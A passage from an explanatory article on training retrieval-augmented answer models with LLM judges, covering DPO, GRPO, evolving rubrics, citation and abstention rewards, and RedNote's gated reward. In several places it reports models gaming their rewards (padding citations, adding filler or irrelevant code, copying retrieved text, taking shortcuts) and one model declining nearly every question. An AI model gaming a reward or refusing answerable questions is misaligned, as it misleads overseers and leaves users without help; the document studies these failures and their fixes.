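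3. For each question, the answer with the highest total became the winner and the one with the lowest total became the loser. If totals were tied, the answer that had used more searches won.
4. The researchers removed answers with formatting errors, such as malformed citations, and pairs whose totals were too close. This left 983 pairs for DPO.

Under the DPO formula, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely it has become since training began, so at the start the winning and losing answers both have a reward of 0 and the loss is 0.69. Yamada and colleagues set β to 0.5. If the winner becomes twice as likely and the loser half as likely, the gap in reward is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss also falls to 0.41 if the winner becomes half as likely and the loser an eighth as likely. DPO therefore trains the policy to separate the two answers, which doesn't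 always make the winner more likely.

On 100 new questions, the average score for clarity rose from 6.71 to 8.18 and for insightfulness from 6.52 to 7.50. Factuality barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.3, and the share of answers with malformed citations rose from 6% to 9%. The evaluation used the same scoring procedure as the training data, with no human check, so the gains in clarity and insightfulness may partly reflect what o3-mini tends to score highly.

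Yamada and colleagues suggest that factuality improved so little because its scores were noisy and covered only some of the questions. The way the scores were added up probably mattered too. The published averages fit a total that gives up to 1 point each for clarity, insightfulness and, where available, factuality. If so, the policy was learning mostly from differences in clarity, which made up about 0.32 of the 0.60-point gap between the average winner and the average loser. Insightfulness made up about 0.23 and factuality only 0.05.

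### Costs, stale labels and inherited errors

Picking the best of many answers requires many judge scores. Yamada and colleagues needed about 50,000 to produce their 983 pairs. Training a reward model takes more work at the start but less judging later. Once GPT-4o had labelled the pairs for RAG-Reward, the 8-billion-parameter reward model could score the policies' new responses, about 48,000 from each policy, without further calls to GPT-4o.

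Labels also go out of date as the policy changes. A good answer is still worth imitating after an update, but the best of 16 answers from an old policy may be worse than a typical answer from the new one. This is a more serious problem for DPO, because a fixed set of pairs may show mistakes that the policy no longer makes and omit its new ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that fixed pairs can reinforce bad behavior in the model that generated the answers. A reward model can score the new answers, but its scores become less reliable as those answers become less similar to the ones in its training pairs.

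The usual remedy for DPO is to keep making new preference pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for the next update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that calling a judge throughout training can be expensive, and describes a compromise in which developers generate and label a batch of new answers before each training round.

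A model doesn't always learn more from fresh pairs of its own answers than from better pairs written by another model. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base version of Mistral, not yet taught to follow instructions, did better when trained on pairs from a much stronger model. Two models that could already follow instructions, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, did better with their own pairs. An answer product usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, so its developers would probably gain from fresh pairs.

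All of these methods pass on the judge's consistent errors. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references and rich formatting sway LLM judges, and that reward models share the judges' preference for longer responses. Suppose a judge prefers an answer because of an impressive but irrelevant citation. SFT on that answer makes the policy more likely to write similar ones. DPO also makes the policy less likely to write the plainer answer that lost. A reward model may learn to give higher scores to any answer with impressive citations. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that such biases can lead to reward hacking.

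Reward models also make errors. Mahan and colleagues found that reward models chose the answer labelled as better about 73% to 74% of the time on new examples from the dataset used for training, compared with 68% for an untrained judge that reasoned before choosing. On a different dataset, the reward models did much worse than judges that the researchers had trained to compare answers in words. Training a reward model can therefore make its scores more accurate on familiar queries but less dependable on unfamiliar ones, which search services receive constantly.

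### Choosing among answers to the same query

Rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO all need a judge that can tell which of several answers to one query is better. The usual test of a judge is its correlation with trusted scores over a large collection of queries and answers, and a judge can do well on that test simply by recognising which queries are easy. In this invented example, the judge scores three answers to each of two queries:

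| Query | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I fix a lawn that's full of weeds? | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | C | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Why is one patch of my lawn dying? | D | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| | E | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | F | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The judge's scores reflect that the second query is harder to answer well, and over all six answers they have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. Yet the judge would choose the worst answer to each query. GRPO and the Bradley–Terry loss use only the differences between the scores of answers to the same query, so neither benefits when the scores reflect which query is harder. GopherCite's "I don't know" rule does benefit, because it compares scores across questions.

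Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data. The main measure was recovery:

Recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

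The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Selecting responses by judge score recovered 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time.

Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In Landesberg's illustration, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top score, the selection is random and has an average quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response. In training, a tied pair is either wasted or decided by another rule. Yamada and colleagues broke ties in favor of more searches, and their agent searched slightly more after training.

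As in the TREC rankings, weak responses in a test can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, but the judge was no better at separating the original four. The pairs in RAG-Reward came from 12 models of very different quality, so its reward model's 83.8% accuracy may overstate how well it chose among 16 responses from a single small policy model.

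A pilot with 24 prompts came closer to rejection sampling because one Llama model wrote all four responses. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge's, but recovery was only 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and Landesberg trained no models. A weak but unbiased judge could still improve a policy slowly over many updates if its choices are slightly better than chance.

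On a shared sample of about 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, and it was generally higher for judges whose scores tracked quality differences among responses to the same prompt. Asking for a direct comparison can also help. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% with separate scores to 61% when GPT-5 saw both responses together. But when judges chose among four responses by comparing every pair, recovery was lower than with separate scores. It fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Good results on pairs may not carry over to larger sets, so a developer who plans to train on the best of 16 answers needs to test the judge on sets of 16 from the policy itself.

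## How is a judge turned into a reward for grounded, well-cited answers?

The simplest reward for a search model needs no judge. When questions have known short answers, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 (2025) this way. The model alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia until it is ready to answer. The reinforcement learning update excludes the retrieved text, since the model didn't write it.

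### The limits of matching a known answer

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of question such models train on: what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people, in the area where the German mechanic Erich Zakowski was born? The reference answer is "expelled by the Soviet Union". The paper's model found that Zakowski was born in East Prussia, searched for the Curonians there, and answered that the Soviet Union expelled them and treated them as fascists. That is correct, but an exact-match program would score it 0 because of the extra words.

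A judge that compares meanings can catch correct answers that exact match rejects. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu et al., 2025) tested exact match on answers to 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually take several steps to answer. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A small judge did worse on its own, at 0.77, but using it only to recheck the answers that exact match had rejected raised the score to 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reference labels, and the small judge had learned from the same model, so these figures may overstate the judge's accuracy.

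Long answers are a bigger problem because they have no reference text to match. Two good answers to the lawn query might have no sentence in common. Matching also doesn't check the evidence, so a model that correctly guessed the fate of the Curonians, or cited a page about something else, would get the same score of 1 as a model that found the right page.

Training on short answers may not prepare a model to write long ones. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) tested Search-R1 on four benchmarks that require long answers, and it averaged 14.9 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model given ten search results, averaged 36.5. The gap may have causes other than the reward, because the two systems use different underlying models and one of the benchmarks scores citations, which Search-R1 doesn't write.

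### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu, a system that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5. They then trained it on about 9,000 questions with a version of GRPO, using eight answers per question at each step.

The main reward is a weighted rubric score, for which GPT-4.1-mini gives the answer a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

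The researchers compared three sources of criteria: a general rubric for every question, covering qualities such as thoroughness and coherence; a rubric that a language model wrote for each question from memory; and one that it wrote for each question after reading search results. Only 22% of the criteria written from memory specified what the answer should say, compared with 56% of those based on a search. The rest were vaguer requests such as "discuss benchmarks", which an answer can satisfy by mentioning the topic and making up the facts.

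After 500 steps of training with fixed rubrics, the average score on the four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with the general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics from memory and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Nearly all the improvement was on SQAv2, which asks for summaries of scientific literature and scores their citations. Scores on the other three benchmarks were flat or lower. The questions in this test were all scientific too, so the policy may have learned to write better literature reviews without becoming a better researcher in general.

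Even a good fixed rubric becomes less useful as training goes on, because a criterion no longer helps the policy learn once every answer in a GRPO group meets it. The policy can also pick up habits that nobody anticipated. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which the criterion did not penalize. In a parallel run, a language model could add criteria during training. It added one against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common.

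DR Tulu's rubrics evolve in this way throughout training:

1. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a set of permanent criteria.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's eight answers side by side, along with what each search found, and suggests up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths that the existing criteria miss. Negative ones penalize faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get perfect citation scores.
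3. GPT-4.1-mini marks the answers on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The software deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark. It keeps up to five of the others, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

Suppose all eight answers to the lawn query name a suitable herbicide, four warn about spraying in hot weather and one suggests a soil test. The scores on these criteria have standard deviations of 0, 0.5 and 0.33, so the software deletes the herbicide criterion and ranks the warning above the soil test. This keeps the criteria that best separate the current answers, which may not be the ones that matter most to readers. If all eight answers left out the warning, its standard deviation would also be 0, and the software would delete that criterion unless it was permanent, even though the policy still had to learn to include the warning.

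When the researchers trained with only the permanent search-based rubrics and no evolving ones, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

### Scoring the citations

DR Tulu also has a separate citation reward. A language model splits the answer into claims and notes which passages each claim cites. The judge then gives each claim two marks:

- **Support (r)** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
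- **Relevance (p)** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The two marks combine into a score for the claim, f = 2rp / (r + p), which is 0 if both marks are 0. The software also calculates validity (v), the share of cited passage IDs that match passages the search actually returned. The full reward is:

Citation reward = 0.6 × average f + 0.4 × v

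Here is how the formula scores the lawn answer from the earlier example, treating each sentence as one claim:

| Claim | Cited passage | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selective herbicide applied in autumn kills dandelions and spares the grass. | A: contains both facts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| You can pull up a small patch by hand in about ten minutes. | B: recommends hand-pulling but gives no time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
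| Mowing high keeps new weeds from taking hold. | C: covers only fertiliser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A green lawn is a pleasure all year round. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average f is 0.67. All three passages are real, so v is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. If the model had made up the ID for passage C, v would be 0.67 and the reward would fall to 0.67.

A reward of 0.80 is generous for an answer in which only one of three citations fully supports its claim. The reward is this high partly because the last sentence gets full marks for containing nothing that needs a source. Without that sentence, the reward would be 0.73, and with a second one like it, 0.84. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding filler, although the rubric might penalize that. The formula also raises half marks for partial support to 0.67, which adds to the effect of any leniency in the judge,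 such as Thakur and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

The relevance mark makes almost no difference. A passage that even partly supports a claim must be relevant to it, and f is 0 whenever the support mark is 0. The validity term also stops mattering once the policy has learned to cite only real passages, because every answer in the group then gets the same 0.4 and GRPO cancels it.

Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge were slowing training. Citation quality later dropped, so they turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. When they split one run into branches with and without the citation reward, overall performance was similar. The rubrics therefore seem to account for most of the overall improvement, but they didn't keep citations accurate by themselves.

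### What DR Tulu gained

The table shows the model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, along with those of OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial product. It also includes a 1,000-step run in which Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, replaced the GPT models as judge and rubric writer. The averages are calculated from the four scores.

| Benchmark | After SFT | 1,000 steps, GPT judge | 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B judge | 4,000 steps, GPT judge | OpenAI Deep Research |
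|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 (science) | 72.3 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 38.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA (academic fields) | 68.5 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general) | 39.0 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Average | 54.5 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu scored about the same as the OpenAI product on average, and cost about $0.002 per query compared with $1.80. It scored higher only on SQAv2, where reinforcement learning raised its citation precision by 25 points and citation recall by 20. OpenAI's product scored slightly higher on the other three benchmarks, although two of those scores come from samples of only 100 questions.

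LLM judges also score the answers on these benchmarks. ResearchQA uses GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that supplied the training reward. The ResearchQA score rose by 7.2 points, about half as much as on SQAv2 or HealthBench, so the shared judge doesn't explain most of the overall gain.

A weak judge may be good enough to teach a model to cite its sources in scientific answers, but it's unclear whether it can teach much else. Shao and colleagues conclude more broadly from the Qwen3-8B run that their method doesn't depend on a strong judge. With the weak judge, however, SQAv2 rose by 13 points and the other three benchmarks by 1.6 at most. The GPT judge also produced most of its early gains on SQAv2, but it did better than the weak judge on HealthBench. Its larger gains elsewhere came after step 1,000, and the weak judge wasn't tested that far.

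An answer can also support its claims well and still reach the wrong conclusion. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, prepared with medical experts, DR Tulu was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini at supporting its claims and combining sources, but those systems gave the correct final answer more often.

### Linking the evidence to the answer

An answer can have a well-supported citation for every sentence and still not justify its conclusion. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed Citation-aware Rubric Rewards to check the connection. They trained on artificial questions that have a short answer but require several linked facts. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and replaces the unknown names with placeholders. The question about the Curonians would become two criteria:

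- Erich Zakowski was born in [place].
- The Curonians who lived in [place] were [answer].

A judge then checks the model's final response in two steps, and software does the third:

1. Does the response name everything the placeholders stand for? Here it must say "East Prussia" as well as giving the answer.
2. Do the cited pages fully support each criterion once the names are filled in?
3. Does each supported criterion connect to the answer, either directly or through names it shares with other supported criteria?

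The reward is the share of criteria that pass all three checks. A response that cites good pages for both facts gets 1. If it cites a good page only for the expulsion, it gets 0.5. If it cites one only for Zakowski's birthplace, it gets 0, because nothing connects that fact to the answer.

The researchers added this reward to the usual one for a correct answer, but only when the answer was correct. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult search questions. The researchers trained the models with a limit of 64,000 tokens for searching and reasoning, then tested them with that limit and with twice that limit.

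| Model and token limit | After SFT | Reward for the answer only | With citation-aware rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 | 22.8% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

Training with the answer-only reward helped at the shorter limit but slightly hurt at the longer one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Models trained this way searched less as training went on, and often settled on an answer that fit the last few clues without checking the others. On a set of questions that every 30-billion-parameter version answered correctly, the number of pages cited fell from 3.8 after SFT to 3.5 with the answer-only reward, and rose to 4.3 with the rubrics. Out of about 10 criteria, the number that passed all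 three checks fell from 4.5 after SFT to 4.0 with the answer-only reward, and rose to 5.2 with the rubrics.

Removing the third check lowered the smaller model's average at the longer limit from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the model learned to collect facts that satisfied individual criteria but were unrelated to its answer.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from training models of the same two sizes on different data. Across five benchmarks, citation-aware rubrics beat the answer-only reward by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger one, compared with 8.0 and 6.0 in the original experiments at the same token limit. In the *EG-GRPO* tests, answer-only training also improved on SFT. The size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the training data and setup.

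The models trained with citation-aware rubrics also wrote better long reports. The larger one scored 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 for the answer-only version and 37.5 after SFT. But the method can't train directly on most questions that people ask a search service, because it needs questions that spell out the facts to find. For example, an answer to "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" should mention hot weather, but the question doesn't include that requirement.

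### Rewarding individual searches

All of these rewards give one score to a whole attempt, which may include a dozen searches. Luo and colleagues' method, EG-GRPO, also rewards the search that found each piece of evidence. It uses a list of the facts needed to answer the question, and this list exists because software built the questions from those facts. A judge finds the first retrieved passage that supports each fact, and the search that returned it earns an equal share of 1. Finding the same fact again earns nothing.

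In the Curonian example, the model's first search found Zakowski's birthplace, the second found only the tribe's earlier history, and the third found the expulsion. Each of the two required facts is worth 0.5, so the searches would earn 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each search also gets credit for later discoveries, reduced by 5% per step, which brings the totals to 0.95, 0.48 and 0.50. Where possible, EG-GRPO then compares each search with searches from other attempts that had already found the same facts. The second search would rate well only if it led to more than those searches did.

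This method beat the answer-only reward by an average of 5.0 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger one. It rewards finding evidence but doesn't check whether the final answer cites it.

### Rewards for declining to answer

If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model that didn't find enough evidence is better off guessing, because a guess might be right and answering "not enough information" always scores 0.

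A small fixed reward for declining is the obvious solution, but it can lead a model to decline almost every question. If the reward is 0.05, a model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with no prior fine-tuning for search, when trained with such a reward, declined 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

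The way GRPO calculates advantages probably contributed to this. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard question, of which 15 are wrong and one declines. With a reward of 0.05 for declining, the mean is about 0.003 and the standard deviation about 0.012, so declining has an advantage of +3.87. A reward of 0.5 would give the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the reward. When no answer in the group is right, a small reward for declining therefore pushes the model towards it as strongly as a large one. Such groups are common early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong, and declining is much easier to learn than searching.

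The researchers' own method sets a different reward for each question. They first measure how often an earlier version of the model answers it correctly (p, with a minimum of 0.05). The reward for declining to answer starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, declining earns 0.45 on a question the model almost never gets right and 0.04 on one it gets right 80% of the time. At that setting, answering becomes the better choice once the chance of being right reaches about one in four. With γ at 1, the chance must reach one in two. During training, the software lowers the reward if the model declines more often than these estimates predict and raises it if the model declines less often.

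The next table shows results for a model that had already learned to search through SFT, averaged over three sets of questions about Wikipedia.

| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Set per question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

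The fixed reward of 0.2 and the per-question reward with γ = 0.2 led to about the same share of wrong answers, but the share of correct answers was 4 points higher with the per-question reward. The researchers consider γ = 0.2 the best setting, based on a score that balances accuracy on all questions against accuracy on those the model tried to answer. Someone more worried about wrong answers might disagree. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the settings can be compared by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which gives 25.0 for γ = 0.2, 29.3 for the fixed reward of 0.8 and 29.9 for γ = 1.

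The per-question reward also gives the model the strongest incentive to decline on subjects it already handles badly. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who ask about minority cultures or less common languages could get the answer "not enough information" more often than others.

### Citing everything

A model can easily exploit a reward for covering the necessary facts by citing every page the search returned. The citations will then include any evidence the search found, but a reader would have to look through all the pages to check a claim.

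To prevent this, the abstention researchers gave their model a citation reward with two parts. A judge with a list of the necessary facts measures how many of them the cited passages contain. It also estimates what share of the citations are irrelevant or redundant, and the penalty is 0 for none, 0.25 for less than a quarter, 0.5 for up to half and 1 for more than half. In the Curonian example, three searches returned 15 passages and the model cited three. Citing all 15 would cover the same facts, but most would be irrelevant or redundant, so the model would get the full penalty. The penalty works only if some answers in a group pad their citations less than others. The main results compare rewards for declining, so they don't show how well the penalty works.

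*Chaining the Evidence* used a simpler limit in training, where the judge considered at most 20 cited pages. The trained model cited an average of only 4.3 pages on the questions examined, so it doesn't seem to have relied on padding there.

DR Tulu's citation reward has no direct protection against useless citations. Its judge reads all the passages cited for a claim as one text, so a claim with one good citation and nine useless ones can still get full marks. The evolving rubrics could catch this, but only if GPT-4.1 writes a criterion against it.

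### The cost and accuracy of judges in training

Checking answers this closely requires many judgments. DR Tulu's policy wrote 256 answers at each step. If each answer had ten criteria, the judge would have given 2,560 marks per step, or about 10 million over the 4,000 steps, before checking any citations. The EG-GRPO judge needs only one pass through each attempt because it checks all the facts together.

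A small specialised judge could also reduce the cost. Ma and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters to check nuggets, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On answers to 84 TREC questions, its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the same model before training and 0.76 for a model with 235 billion parameters. On longer research reports, the three models scored 0.57, 0.42 and 0.61. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, not with people, and the researchers haven't yet used the small judge to train a search model.

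Producing the nuggets also takes a lot of processing, even when judging with them takes little. The software that produces them searches, rewrites the query and searches again until it stops finding new passages, which takes one to two hours per question. For the roughly 9,000 questions in DR Tulu's training, that would take 9,000 to 18,000 hours of processing, although many questions could run at once.

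Human checks of judges used in training have been encouraging but small. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge for citation-aware rubrics, agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 criteria. Qwen-Flash, the judge for EG-GRPO, agreed with people 91.0% of the time on whether the retrieved text supported a fact, and 94.0% of the time on which passage supported it first. These rates are far above the 56% agreement between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors, probably because the training judges had an easier task. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on single facts written in advance, while GPT-4o chose among three labels for whole sentences from answers.

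The EG-GRPO check covered only 67 facts from 10 attempts. The judge's 91.0% accuracy corresponds to six wrong verdicts, which is too few to show whether it tends to be too lenient or too strict. Even if the 67 verdicts were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and facts from the same attempt probably aren't independent. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most of the facts are unsupported. In a larger sample of training attempts, the typical successful one found 42% of the necessary facts and the typical failed one found 26%, so a judge that always answered "not supported" would be right about 58% to 74% of the time on attempts like these.

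## How are several scores combined into one reward, and did it work in a live product?

An answer product has to satisfy many criteria, but GRPO needs a single number for each answer. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues described how they combined 20 scores into one reward to train SearchLLM, the model behind RedNote's AI search, and how the model performed with real users.

In one example, a user asked why a succulent's leaves had tumor-like bumps. An earlier version of the model, trained only with SFT, correctly identified the disease as anthracnose and gave clear treatment steps. But it said the cause was bacterial and recommended antibiotics, which wouldn't help because anthracnose is a fungal disease. SearchLLM recommended fungicides. The earlier answer was relevant and well organised, so a reward that averages many qualities could still have scored it highly.

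### Twenty criteria in two layers

Wu and colleagues divide their criteria into nine bottom-line constraints, which every answer is supposed to meet, and eleven behavioral objectives, which the model can trade off against each other.

| Layer | Group | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Hallucination (4) | Errors in the first sentence, unsupported claims, wrong general knowledge, and failure to decline when there is no evidence |
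| Bottom line | Basic quality (3) | Contradictions, gibberish, and repeating or contradicting earlier turns |
| Bottom line | Format (2) | Structure and length |
| Behavioral | Query (2) | Answering the question that the user asked, and planning the answer well |
| Behavioral | Evidence (5) | Choosing sources that are useful, relevant, consistent, varied and sufficient |
| Behavioral | Richness (1) | Variety of claims |
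| Behavioral | Usability (3) | Staying on topic, putting the main answer first and avoiding repetition |

Simple rules check structure and length, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judges the other 18 criteria. The policy writes 16 answers to each query, so each query needs up to 288 verdicts. The reward system ran on 16 of the 18 groups of processors used in the experiments.

RedNote calibrated the judges against human labels. The data included 40,000 examples from search logs, with past failures added. For objective criteria, annotators marked a single answer as passing or failing. For subjective criteria, they chose between two answers. They could see the query, the retrieved posts and the model's plan for answering.

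The calibration used two groups of annotators, and only the first saw the judge's reasoning. Reading the reasoning can help a person find where the judge went wrong, but it can also lead them to accept a bad verdict, as may have happened when TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's labels first. The second group's labels are free of that influence.

The researchers tested the finished reward system on 2,800 pairs of answers that experts had compared. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the share of pairs in which the expert's choice gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The reward system reached 86.5%, compared with 70.9% for a judge trained to reason before scoring and 72.1% for a model that wrote a rubric for each query.

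The difference was largest for hallucinations. The reward system agreed with experts 91.9% of the time on whether an answer's claims were free of them, compared with 66.8% for the rubrics and 52.9% for the trained judge. The system's weakest result was 78.2%, for spotting contradictions within an answer.

These results are good evidence that the calibration worked, since they measure agreement with the kind of experts the judges were calibrated to match. They are weaker evidence of how well the system ranks 16 answers from one policy, because the test pairs, like those in RAG-Reward, came from a mix of writers, in this case people and several past versions of the model.

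### A weighted sum and a gate

The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by a weight and add them up. Wu and colleagues expected that a policy trained on such a sum would pursue the easy points, such as those for length, at the expense of accuracy. They therefore calculated the two layers separately and multiplied the results:

B = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

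U = weighted average of the behavioral scores

R = B × U

Here s₁ to sₘ are the bottom-line scores, each between 0 and 1, and δ is a small constant, set to 0.01. B is a geometric mean, so a single score near zero lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average. Because B multiplies U, good behavioral scores add little to the reward unless the bottom-line scores are also good.

In this invented example, answer A is rich and readable but fails a bottom-line check because it makes up a fact. Answer B passes every check but is thin and badly organised.

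| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-line checks passed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Behavioral score (U) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum, with 0.1 for each check and 0.7 for U | 0.865 | 0.58 |
| Gate (B) | 0.21 | 1 |
| Gated reward (B × U) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The failed check contributes 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The cube root of that is 0.21, so A loses 79% of its reward and B wins. Under the weighted sum, A loses only 0.1 for the failed check and wins easily. But the result depends on the weights. If each check and U had a weight of 0.25, the sum would also favor B, by 0.85 to 0.74.

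The gate weakens as the number of checks grows, because B is an average over all of them. If A failed one check out of nine, B would fall only to about 0.60, and A would again get the higher reward, 0.57 to 0.40. SearchLLM has nine bottom-line criteria, so if each counts separately, a very good answer with one serious fault can still beat a plain answer with none. Some faults would make an answer fail more than one check. If A had a made-up fact in its opening sentence, it could fail both the first-sentence check and the check on claims, which would lower the gate to 0.36 and A's reward to 0.34, but if the same mistake came later, A might fail only one check.

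Even with nine checks, the policy has a strong incentive to fix the fault, because passing the failed check would raise A's reward from 0.57 to 0.95. Under the weighted sum in the table, passing it would add only 0.1.

The constant δ keeps tiny differences between near-zero scores from having large effects on the gate. Without it, raising one of three scores from 0.0001 to 0.01 would multiply the gate by 4.6, although no judge can reliably measure such a small difference. With δ at 0.01, the same change multiplies the gate by about 1.26.

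This smoothing has a drawback in GRPO. Suppose all 16 answers to a query fail the same check and pass the rest. The gate multiplies every reward by 0.60, but GRPO cancels that common factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The policy learns to prefer the faulty answer with the best behavioral score, as strongly as if there were no gate. If a failed check made the reward zero, all 16 answers would tie and the policy would learn nothing from them.

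*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) avoids learning from such groups by using rubrics only to accept or reject whole groups of answers, not as part of the reward. When the researchers instead added the same rubric judgments to the reward, results were worse on both a text-revision task and medical questions. In the revision task, the policy ended up making no revisions.

### What the gate added at RedNote

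Wu and colleagues compared several training methods that started from the same SFT model. This table shows each model's average scores from the reward system.

| Criteria | SFT | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO, weighted sum | GRPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
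| Query | 0.917 | 0.972 | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Evidence | 0.581 | 0.588 | 0.612 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gated model has the best score in every row except basic quality, where it is slightly behind the weighted sum, DPO and rejection sampling. The researchers say it does better because it avoids a "seesaw effect", in which a model trained on a weighted sum gives up bottom-line quality to gain behavioral points. They report seeing this at times during training. But the weighted-sum model ended with higher scores than the SFT model in all seven rows, including the three bottom-line groups. The gate's largest advantage over the sum, 0.123, was in use of evidence, which is part of the behavioral layer. The gate may well have helped, but these scores don't show that it helped by preventing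 a loss of accuracy.

Rejection sampling also did better than the weighted sum in five of the seven rows, although it is a much simpler method. It did much worse on hallucination, scoring 0.926 against the sum's 0.971.

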